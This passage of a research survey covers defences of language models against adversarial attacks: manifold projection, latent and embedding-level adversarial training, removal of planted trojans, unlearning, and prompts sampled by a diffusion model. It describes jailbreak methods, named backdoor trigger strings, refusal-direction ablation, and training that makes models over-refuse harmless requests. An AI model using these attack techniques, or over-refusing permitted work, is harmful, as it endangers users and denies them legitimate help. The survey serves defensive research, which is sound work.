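Nguyen and Luu's Textual Manifold-based Defense (TMD) uses the manifold when the classifier runs instead of during adversarial training. It replaces the summary vector $t$ of each incoming text with a nearby vector from a generator trained on natural texts:

$$\hat{t} = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z \in \{z_1, \dots, z_k\}} \|G(z, c_t) - t\|_2$$

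A separate network first predicts which cluster $c_t$ the text belongs to. TMD then draws $k$ random codes, generates a vector from each, and passes the closest one to the classifier.

For BERT on AGNEWS, TMD raised average robust accuracy from 35.4% to 58.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 94.3%. For RoBERTa on IMDB, it raised robust accuracy from 1.8% to 59.6%. SMAAT's robust accuracy is higher (73.5% and 72.9%), but the results are not directly comparable. Altinisik and colleagues report the same figures for TMD as Nguyen and Luu, but different figures for the unprotected models. On IMDB, for example, unprotected BERT had 3.3% robust accuracy in Nguyen and Luu's tests and 8.7% in Altinisik and colleagues' tests.

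Nguyen and Luu also used TMD's generator to test whether attacks move texts off the manifold. They measured the distance from each IMDB review's summary vector to its projection onto the manifold. Adversarial reviews lay clearly farther away than unaltered ones, while reviews with the same share of words randomly replaced by synonyms lay about as close as unaltered ones. Texts therefore leave the manifold because of the words the attacker chooses, not merely because words are replaced.

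This is better evidence than the projection errors from principal components, because the generator can fit separate, curved clusters and the random replacements provide a control. However, an attack stops once the classifier's output changes, so the altered review will tend to sit just across the boundary between positive and negative. If training has pulled the two classes into separate clusters, few natural reviews lie there, and "off-manifold" could mean little more than "close to the decision boundary". Taking the same measurements on natural reviews that are hard to classify would help to distinguish being off the manifold from being near the boundary.

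Other results make it doubtful that the classifier's robustness comes from accurate projection. Drawing more random codes slightly reduced robustness, even though searching harder for the closest point should improve the projection. Refining the codes by gradient descent lowered BERT's accuracy under one attack from 33.7% to between 26.5% and 33.1%, depending on the step size. Nguyen and Luu suggest that a harder search finds improbable codes whose vectors are close to the input but not on the true manifold.

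Randomness could also contribute. TMD draws new codes for each input, which obscures the small changes in confidence that guide a word attack. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) cites experiments in which randomizing the input was enough to defeat many adversarial texts. RSMI, a defence that masks important words and adds random noise to the network's layers, has no model of the manifold. In Altinisik and colleagues' table, it beat TMD in ten of twelve comparisons, tied one and lost one, though its clean accuracy was usually somewhat lower.

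When Nguyen and Luu replaced the generator with one that couldn't represent separate clusters, BERT's accuracy under the same attack fell from 33.7% to 4.3%, and RoBERTa's from 51.6% to 2.9%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. A generator with a single connected range has to fill the gaps between clusters, so it can reproduce an adversarial vector that lies in a gap instead of moving it to a cluster. The successful version sends every text to one cluster or another. An attacker who knows this could look for words that make TMD choose the wrong cluster, much as Jalal and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN through its generator. The three word-level attacks that Nguyen and Luu tested don't specifically target that step.

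## What does latent adversarial training perturb, and what has it achieved?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's hidden activations, often to values that no real input would produce. It has protected models against several attacks and trojans that training did not include, usually better than perturbing the inputs did. The benefit varies widely, and a version that perturbs only token embeddings has made some models' ordinary answers much worse. SMAAT, which perturbs one layer of a text classifier, is also a form of LAT.

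### Latent codes and hidden activations

"Latent" has different meanings in latent adversarial training (LAT) and in the on-manifold image attacks. The image attacks changed the latent code of a separate generator, so the classifier still received a complete picture. LAT uses no generator and instead perturbs the model's own activations partway through the network as it processes a real text. The remaining layers then work from the altered activations, and there may be no text that would have produced them.

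Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, acknowledge that "not all latent states are inducible by real inputs" and see this as a source of the method's power. A trojan may respond only to a password that nobody would guess. A search over texts would almost never find the password, but a search over activations might trigger the same behaviour without it.

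Suppose the early layers compute activations $f(x)$ from an input $x$, and the later layers $g$ turn them into an answer. For a loss $L$ and the correct answer $y$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, y\big) \;\ge\; \max_{x':\, \|f(x')-f(x)\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x')),\, y\big)$$

The right side covers every text $x'$ whose activations lie within $\epsilon$ of the original ones. A model that withstands all perturbations on the left therefore withstands all these texts, including ones that no developer thought to test. The inequality guarantees nothing about texts whose activations lie farther away. Another drawback is that the model must learn to handle activations that will never occur in use.

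Researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to its activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that the resulting activations almost surely match those of no prompt. The intuition is that a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, so the activations they can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Even a vector chosen to match another prompt's activations at one token position will almost surely fail to match them at the next.

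The theorems don't cover LAT, which searches for a new perturbation for each input, but the counting argument suggests the same result. This result is weak because even a perturbation of one part in a billion would miss every reachable point. How far the altered activations are from those of natural prompts matters more for LAT, and Mishra and colleagues' proof doesn't establish that distance. Adam Jermyn proposed in 2022 that attacks should stay close to the activations of natural prompts, and a later section discusses whether they should.

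### How the training works

One round of LAT, in Casper and colleagues' version, has five steps:

1. Choose a layer and a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the perturbation.
2. Run a batch of inputs through the network up to that layer.
3. Search for the perturbation $\delta$ that most raises the loss, using projected gradient descent as in pixel attacks.
4. Clip the perturbed activations to the range that the unperturbed activations cover in the batch.
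5. Hold the perturbation fixed and update the model's weights so that it gives the correct answer anyway.

The next round attacks the updated model. Like SMAAT, the training minimizes the average loss under the worst perturbation of the chosen layer.

Casper and colleagues clip activations to reduce the risk of moving them to "an irrelevant part of the latent space". Their description doesn't make clear whether each neuron has its own range or all neurons share one. If each has its own, then neuron $j$ of the perturbed activation becomes

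$$\tilde{h}_j = \min\Big(\max\big(h_j+\delta_j,\; \min_b h_{b,j}\big),\; \max_b h_{b,j}\Big)$$

where $b$ runs over the inputs in the batch. This keeps every neuron at a familiar value but ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons always have equal values between −1 and 1. Clipping still allows one to be 1 while the other is −1, a combination that no input in the batch comes close to. The clipped activation is therefore not necessarily typical, and it may still be unreachable.

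The size limit is just as crude, since some neurons vary much more than others. Casper and colleagues also tried scaling the perturbation by each neuron's standard deviation, but found no clear difference. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, object that a ball around an activation need not contain all the internal states that could lead to harmful behaviour. They instead train the first third of the network to find new ways to represent harmful requests, and the middle third to make those representations harmless. They report that the method blocks over 99% of one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training), but LAT is not among their main baselines.

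With eight search steps, the search for perturbations takes about two-thirds of LAT's computation, according to He, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, partly by searching on a smaller copy of the model, with a moderate loss of robustness. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes LAT with a longer search of 16 steps. This version perturbs the token embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with an L2 limit of 6.0, and makes four weight updates per round.

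### Attacks and trojans that training did not include

Casper and colleagues wanted to prevent failures that developers have not foreseen. They perturb activations only as a training tool and do not assume that a real attacker can change them. In each experiment, they planted trojans by training a model on poisoned data and then trained it further on clean data. They compared LAT with adversarial perturbations of the input and with random perturbations of the activations. For text, they applied the input perturbations to the token embeddings.

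The image experiment used a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet, with eight trojans. Patches of 64 by 64 pixels triggered four of them, and natural features already present in some photographs triggered the other four. LAT perturbed the activations after the last convolutional block. The researchers then tested the network on the trojans and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training.

They varied the perturbation limit and saved many versions of each network, since greater robustness often lowers accuracy on clean data. The best versions form a Pareto frontier, where no other version is better on both measures. LAT's increase in the area under this frontier was 68% larger than input training's for the unseen attacks, 68% larger for patch trojans and 1.5% larger for natural-feature trojans. These percentages compare the two increases and are not gains in accuracy, so 68% means that LAT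 added 1.68 units of area for each unit input training added.

Input training was a weak baseline in this experiment, leaving most versions of the network more vulnerable to the unseen attacks than before. But Casper and colleagues trained for only one epoch. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on ten ImageNet classes, 20 epochs of norm-bounded training helped against all seven unseen attacks, so longer input training might have narrowed the gap here too.

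LAT's advantage almost disappeared in text classification. The model, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to recognize descriptions of people being injured. Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in the training data, each a mislabelled sentence repeated 250 times. LAT improved performance by 1.1% more than embedding perturbations did on adversarial texts written by people, and by 1.0% more on trojans. LAT did better than the other methods where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but not everywhere on the frontier.

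For text generation, they trained Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, with eight trojans mixed in. Each trojan linked a keyword such as "charlie" to a nonsense sentence. Further training on desirable text was then supposed to make the model forget both the undesirable text and the trojans. The results depended on the data:

| Data set | Forgetting undesirable text | Forgetting trojans |
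|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | No clear difference | LAT better |
| BeaverTails | LAT better | Embedding perturbations better |

The trojans were the same in both rows, so the choice of clean data reversed the ranking. With some settings and stopping times, all three methods, even random perturbations, made a trojan more entrenched. A developer who doesn't know the trigger could not measure this and might mistake a model with a stronger trojan for a repaired one.

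The choice of layer adds to the uncertainty. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose those that performed well both on clean data and under attack. For the text classifier, they made this choice using the same kind of human-written attacks as in the main comparison, which could explain some of its 1% advantage. Their results also partly conflict with Altinisik and colleagues' theory of intrinsic dimension, which favours late layers in encoders and early layers in image networks. Casper and colleagues got the best results from layer 3 of 24 in the encoder DeBERTa and from a very late layer in the image network ResNet-50, though their use of layer 4 of 32 in Llama 2 fits the theory. The two groups tested against different attacks, so the best layer may depend on the type of attack as well as on the shape of the data.

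### Perturbing token embeddings towards a harmful answer

The attacks in Casper and colleagues' experiments were untargeted: they pushed the model away from the correct answer without aiming for any particular mistake. A targeted attack aims for a specific bad answer $\tilde{y}$, such as instructions for building a bomb:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

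Training then makes a safe answer more likely, and the harmful one less likely, while the perturbation is present.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) applied targeted attacks to token embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), lets the attacker move each token's embedding by up to 5–10% of the average embedding size, in ten steps. The model learns to answer "Sorry, I can't do that" to harmful requests, and trains on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't refuse everything.

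The main benefit is speed. One weight update took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2, an earlier method that trains against actual prompt suffixes found with GCG. Over a whole training run, Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 uses at least 299 times as much computation as CAT.

Training against embedding perturbations also protected against attacks that use real text, but not equally against all of them. On Mistral-7B, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5%, and that of AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, from 65% to zero. The success rate of PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request in ordinary prose, fell only from 90% to 77.5% (see the next section). The tests used 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

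Fine-tuning the small model Gemma with a variant of the method that used no perturbations brought no robustness, so the safe answers alone do not explain these gains. Across versions of Gemma trained with different perturbation limits, resistance to embedding attacks correlated with resistance to GCG ($r = 0.99$). However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that only four versions were compared, so the correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks.

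Xhonneux and colleagues also found that many multiple-choice tests of helpfulness leave out the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant, although safety tests include it. A model can therefore refuse most requests in conversation and still score well on the helpfulness tests. Of 40 harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story", the R2D2 model answered 42.5%, while a Zephyr model trained with CAT answered 97.5%.

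### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

A perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so it is unclear why training on it should protect against real prompts. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, address this with a simplified transformer that solves regression problems. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples and a new case to predict. An embedding matrix $W$ turns each example into a vector, and the training attacker may move each vector by up to $\epsilon$. The test attacker changes the last $M$ examples themselves, by up to $\rho$ each, much as a jailbreak suffix changes the end of a prompt.

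Fu and Wang proved that the trained model's error under the test attack is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right) + O(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. Since $\epsilon$ appears only in the denominator, a larger training perturbation lowers the bound. If all the singular values equal 1, raising $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 halves the first term.

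This explains less than it seems to, because the bound falls only if the singular values stay the same, and training also determines the embedding matrix. A model could weaken the effect of a fixed-size perturbation by enlarging its embeddings, and if all singular values grow in proportion to $\epsilon$, the first term doesn't fall at all. Fu and Wang used $\epsilon = 0.05$ for real language models, and $0.05^4$ is about 0.000006, which would hardly change the bound unless the smallest singular value were also very small. The proof also relies on a simplified training loss and a model without the nonlinear attention of real transformers, and it covers embeddings, not deeper layers.

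The bound also suggests avoiding both very large and very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of these values, in a method called ER-CAT. The table shows, in percent, GCG's success rate and the share of answers that a judge model preferred to an older reference model's.

| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | Preferred, original | Preferred, CAT | Preferred, ER-CAT |
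|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 15.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 16.8 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

CAT made every model more robust to GCG, but the share of preferred answers fell by 14 to 75 points. Robustness training can therefore make a chat model's answers much worse, whereas text classifiers showed small losses.

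ER-CAT gave much better answers than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral, and much worse ones on Llama 3.1. These results don't test the theory well, because Fu and Wang also cut the weight on the safety part of the loss to one-fifth of its usual value in ER-CAT, which alone could account for the better answers. Varying the strength of the singular-value penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 made little consistent difference. Fu and Wang report no run with the lower safety weight and no penalty.

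### Jailbreaks

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, extended targeted attacks to deeper layers. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own limit, and changed only the activations at the prompt's tokens, not those of the answer. For a harmless answer $c$ and a harmful answer $r$, the model minimizes

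$$-\log P(c \mid \delta) \;-\; \log\big(1-P(r \mid \delta)\big) \;+\; L_{\text{benign}}$$

The attacker minimizes the first two terms with $c$ and $r$ swapped. The third term preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary, unperturbed requests.

To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with refusal training and embedding perturbations. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent, and those for the two trained versions are averages over three training runs. Prefilling starts the model's reply with the first words of a compliant answer, AutoPrompt is another gradient-guided search for text, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

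| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding perturbations and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the deeper layers from that of the embeddings. The Llama 2 experiments included a version with embedding perturbations alone, and no attack succeeded against it more than 4.3% of the time. LAT had the best average robustness in these experiments, but it had little room to improve on that version. Compared with R2D2, LAT did as well or better on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

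Success rates also depend on the automatic grader. With a different grader, GCG's success rate against the original Llama 3 was 59.6% instead of 19.7%, though the ranking of the methods stayed similar. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks but much worse against prefilling and GCG, so aiming at the harmful answer probably matters. The LAT model still complied with a plain question about the history of Molotov cocktails and how to make one.

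### Trojans with an unknown trigger

LAT's clearest success was on five language models in which other researchers had planted trojans. Each model gave harmful answers when a secret string appeared in the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues trained these models, with and without LAT, to prefer harmless answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They did not use the trigger, but they knew roughly what kind of behaviour to remove.

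A reward model scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. The table covers four of the five trojans.

| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

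DPO alone left all four models unsafe when the trigger was present, while adding LAT raised every score to about zero or higher. This supports the idea that a search over activations can find a trojan's behaviour without knowing its trigger. But the trigger still lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, so some of its effect probably remained, unless the reward model penalizes the odd trigger strings themselves. General-knowledge scores fell by less than one percentage point in these runs.

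Sheshadri and colleagues' results may differ from Casper and colleagues' mixed results on trojans because their attack was targeted. Casper and colleagues' trojans produced nonsense sentences, which their untargeted attack was not designed to elicit. Sheshadri and colleagues' attack targeted harmful answers, which their trojans also produced. Targeted LAT may therefore work well only when developers can guess what the hidden behaviour looks like.

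### Unlearning

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to make models unlearn specific knowledge, such as Llama 2's knowledge of the Harry Potter books. GPT-4 rated how much the model's answers revealed about the books, from 0 to 1. When the prompt contained a summary of the books, the original model scored 0.575, compared with 0.116 after unlearning without LAT and 0.039 after unlearning with LAT. Adding LAT lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.6% to 43.9%.

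In a variation on this test, Sheshadri and colleagues measured the main directions in which activations vary and allowed larger perturbations along those. They argue that a limit that is the same in every direction is unnatural because activations vary more in some directions than in others. With this change, LAT no longer reduced MMLU accuracy (44.0%, compared with 43.2% without LAT), but it also did much less for unlearning. With a summary in the prompt, the score fell only from 0.130 to 0.119. Following the natural variation of the activations thus seems to have preserved ability but lost much of the unlearning benefit. However, the experiment also trained a smaller set of added weights, so the shape of the perturbations may not be the only cause.

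The other test tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security from Zephyr-7B. Plain gradient ascent, which trains a model to do badly on the unwanted material, lowered accuracy on biology questions from 62.5% to 37.4%. Adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But repeatedly retraining on just two of the forgotten examples brought accuracy back to 63.0% without LAT and 55.4% with it. Across the methods and subjects tested, this retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. Most of the knowledge had therefore survived in a form the model could quickly use again. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support, but do not confirm, the hypothesis that LAT removes the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour.

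Others have since applied targeted LAT to milder failures. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), the attack pushes a model to agree with undesirable statements from a personality questionnaire, and the training teaches it not to agree with them.

### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

In chat models, a single direction in the activations seems to capture much of the difference between requests they refuse and requests they answer. Anyone who can edit the activations can remove that direction and make a model much less likely to refuse. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) asked whether LAT spreads refusal over more directions, which might make this tampering harder.

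They found the opposite in Llama-2-7B-chat. They compared activations for pairs of harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of the variation in the differences lay along the main directions. The first two directions accounted for roughly half of the variation in the original model and in the model trained on embedding perturbations, but about three-quarters after untargeted LAT. Most of the increase came from the second direction, which had accounted for little of the variation before.

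The refusal direction taken from the LAT model was also the most effective at disabling refusal in all three models. The LAT model resisted directions taken from other models slightly better, but it was more vulnerable to its own. When each model was attacked with its own direction, the difference between the LAT model and the original was small enough to be chance, while the embedding-trained model clearly did better than both.

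Abbas and colleagues studied one model and one method of removing refusal, and that method requires access to the model's activations. LAT is meant to prevent failures on real inputs, so a model trained with it could be easier to tamper with in this way and still respond more safely to users' prompts.

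## Does training on natural prompts protect language models better?

Natural prompts improve adversarial training, but mainly when combined with perturbations of the token embeddings. A model trained on natural prompts alone is still vulnerable to scrambled text and optimized suffixes. The largest gains are against prompts from the same generator that supplied the training prompts. Nobody seems to have tested whether these gains extend to translated or past-tense requests.

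### Rephrasing a request in the past tense

A natural prompt is one that a person might plausibly write, rather than a string optimized against a particular model. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) showed that such prompts can easily defeat a model trained against optimized ones. They used GPT-3.5 to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted the attack as successful if any of them got a harmful answer. R2D2, which was trained against GCG suffixes, answered 23% of the direct requests and 98% of the reworded ones. GPT-4o went from 1% to 88%. They report no result for Zephyr, the model R2D2 was made from, so R2D2's training may have helped a little or not at all.

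This particular failure was simple to fix. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, then tested it on 50 others. The attack success rate fell from 74% to 24% when these examples made up 2% of the training data, and to 2% or less with larger shares. But the model also refused more harmless requests on similar topics. It had refused 3% of them before fine-tuning, and refused 6% with the smallest share of past-tense examples and 61% with the largest.

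The test requests were new, but the kind of rewording was the same as in training. A developer can't list every kind of rewording in advance.

### Data-specific and model-specific prompts

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) try to sample natural attacks instead of listing them. They base their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), on a distinction between two kinds of prompt that may draw out a harmful answer. A data-specific prompt works because harmful content tends to follow prompts like it in ordinary text. It should work on many language models, since they learn from much of the same text. A model-specific prompt exploits a peculiarity of one model and should rarely work on others.

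Let $q$ be the true distribution of prompts $x$ and responses $y$, and let $h(y)=1$ mean that a response is harmful. Hu and colleagues call a prompt data-specific if it has a high probability among prompts with harmful responses:

$$\tilde{q}(x) = q\big(x \mid h(y)=1\big) = \frac{q(x)\;P\big(h(y)=1 \mid x\big)}{P\big(h(y)=1\big)}$$

A prompt is model-specific if this probability is lower than the corresponding one for the model under attack.

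The last expression, which follows from Bayes' rule, shows that a data-specific prompt has to be fairly common as well as likely to get a harmful response. A past-tense question in English fits this description, but a request in isiZulu is too rare, since the language makes up about 0.001% of a standard collection of web text. Hu and colleagues nevertheless name translation as one of the failures that DAT should address.

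To test the distinction, the researchers tried attacks made for Llama-3-8B on five other models, two of which had defences. Prompts sampled from a diffusion language model worked on the other models much more often than GCG suffixes or randomly scrambled requests did, and were more varied.

### Two errors in robust risk

Adversarial training minimizes an average worst-case loss. Ideally, this average would cover all the data a model could meet, which Hu and colleagues call the population robust risk, $R_{\text{pop}}(\theta)$, but in practice it covers only a small training set. Training can therefore suffer from an approximation error, when the training prompts don't represent the population. It can also suffer from an optimization error, when the search misses the worst perturbation $\delta$ around a training prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that CAT and LAT deal with the optimization error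 but neglect the approximation error.

The two errors are harder to separate than this suggests. In Hu's experiments, the limit on embedding perturbations was 10 million, so large that only the number of search steps constrained the attack in practice. The allowed region around any training prompt therefore contains every other prompt of the same length, in any tense or language. If CAT had solved its inner problem exactly, the model would have withstood them all, so its failure on new wording could count as an optimization error too. The practical point still holds, because a 20-step search follows the steepest rise in loss and may never come near a plausible rewording.

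### Filling in the prompt for a given answer

DAT requires a prompt that fits a given harmful answer, whereas an ordinary language model writes an answer to a given prompt. A diffusion language model can generate such a prompt because it learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a text. Hu and colleagues fix the answer and use the diffusion model LLaDA-8B to fill in the prompt, a procedure called inpainting.

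They did this for 100 types of request from HarmBench, a standard collection for safety tests. For each type they sampled 1,000 prompts, ran them on the model they were about to train, and kept the 16 whose answers an automatic judge rated most harmful. DAT then applies CAT to the resulting 1,600 prompts:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)} \Big[\max_{\delta} \; \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

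Here $D_{\text{harm}}$ is the set of harmful answers, $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model and $r$ is a refusal. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those it gave before training.

DAT thus changes only where the perturbation starts. The attack begins at a sampled prompt, then moves the prompt's embeddings off the manifold without any effective limit. A good result for DAT would be evidence for adding natural starting points to adversarial training, but not for confining the perturbations to natural text.

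It is also uncertain how natural the starting points are. Hu and colleagues chose prompts for their effect on the target model, not for whether anyone would write them, and note that the samples vary in linguistic quality. Choosing the best 16 of 1,000 on one model could favour prompts that exploit that model's peculiarities, though the transfer test suggests that many sampled prompts also work on other models.

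### What the fidelity bound guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that training on sampled prompts approximates training on the true distribution if the diffusion model is accurate enough. They measure accuracy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1. If this distance between the true prompts and the sampled ones is at most $\varepsilon$ on average, and the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

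$$|R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the risk on sampled prompts. The proof is short. For one harmful answer, the average loss under the two distributions can differ by at most $2M$ times their distance, and averaging over the answers gives the result.

The bound is correct but may be too loose to be informative. Two averages between $-M$ and $M$ always differ by at most $2M$, so the theorem adds little when $\varepsilon$ is close to 1. It could well be that high for open-ended text, where two good models can spread their probability over largely different sentences. Hu and colleagues don't estimate $\varepsilon$. The bound also doesn't account for the selection of the 16 most effective prompts, which changes the distribution, or for the sampling error from using so few.

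A persistent attacker can succeed even when the average risk is low. If a model fails on one natural prompt in 1,000, an attacker who tries 1,000 independent prompts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Results on Llama-3-8B

The tests used five attacks on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a collection similar to HarmBench. The inpainting attack uses prompts sampled from a diffusion model. Best-of-N tries 1,000 copies of a request with randomly scrambled words, changed capitals and altered characters. GCG and PAIR work as described earlier, and the fifth attack samples 1,000 answers to the unaltered request. An attack succeeds if it gets at least one harmful answer.

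Hu and colleagues compared DAT with several defences, including a version of MixAT (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025), which applies embedding perturbations to persuasive rewordings of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Its last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Training | Inpainting | Best-of-N | GCG | PAIR | Any of the five | XSTest |
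|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98 | 99 | 39 | 30 | 100 | 66.0 |
| LAT | 94 | 0 | 9 | 15 | 94 | 44.4 |
| CAT | 88 | 0 | 4 | 13 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 77 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Sampled prompts only | 23 | 88 | 20 | 13 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 32 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 36 | 46.4 |

LAT and CAT hardly reduced the success of sampled prompts, but they stopped every Best-of-N attack, even though neither trained on scrambled text. Training on sampled prompts alone helped against sampled prompts but much less against Best-of-N attacks. This resembles the results for images, where on-manifold training did little against pixel attacks and norm-bounded training did little against on-manifold attacks.

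DAT protected well against both kinds of attack and cut worst-case attack success to 36%. On the larger model Qwen2.5-14B, worst-case success was 18% after DAT, 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT. Against inpainting on Llama, DAT did slightly worse than training on sampled prompts alone, but with 100 requests the nine-point difference could be due to chance.

Increasing the number of sampled prompts per type of request from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of inpainting from 54% to 22%, with little change on XSTest. In the main comparison, a DAT model trained with the same number of prompts had a success rate of 32%, so training settings alone can shift the result by ten points.

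Another experiment compared the 16 most effective of each 1,000 prompts with the 16 least effective. Robustness, meaning the share of requests on which inpainting failed, was 78% with the most effective prompts and 39% with the least effective, when adjusted to equal compliance with harmless requests. With only one effective prompt per type, robustness was still 46%. Hu and colleagues conclude that data-specific prompts are necessary.

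The experiment ranked prompts by how well they drew harmful answers from the target model, so it establishes only that training on successful attacks is better than training on failed ones. A prompt in the bottom 16 may be incoherent or unrelated to the request. To show that naturalness matters, the experiment would need to compare natural prompts with the same number of equally effective unnatural ones, such as successful GCG suffixes.

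### The same generator in training and testing

Inpainting produced both DAT's training prompts and the attack on which DAT has its largest advantage. The training and test requests came from different collections, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion state that most of JailbreakBench's requests are unique to it, so the model didn't merely memorize the test. But DAT was trained on 1,600 examples of this generator's phrasing, while LAT, CAT and MixAT were trained on none. Familiarity with that phrasing must explain part of the gap between 88% and 32%.

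PAIR is the best available check because its rewordings come from another language model. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 8 of 100 requests after DAT and 13 after CAT, a difference too small to support a conclusion. On Qwen2.5-14B, it succeeded on none after DAT and 14 after CAT, which is unlikely to be chance. So sampled prompts probably help against rewordings from another source. But after MixAT, which uses no sampled prompts, PAIR's success rates on the two models were 3% and 2%.

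Hu's version of PAIR was also fairly weak, succeeding on only 30% of requests against the original Llama-3-8B, compared with 67.5% in Dékány's tests. PAIR's results also vary widely between runs. When Dékány and colleagues ran it three times against the same CAT-trained Zephyr model, it succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of 40 requests. A stronger version, repeated several times, might show the differences between the defences more clearly.

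Hu and colleagues open with rewriting prompts in the past tense and translating them as examples of attacks that adversarial training misses, but they didn't test DAT on either, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test LAT on them. Fu and Wang's proof for CAT doesn't cover these attacks because they rewrite the whole prompt.

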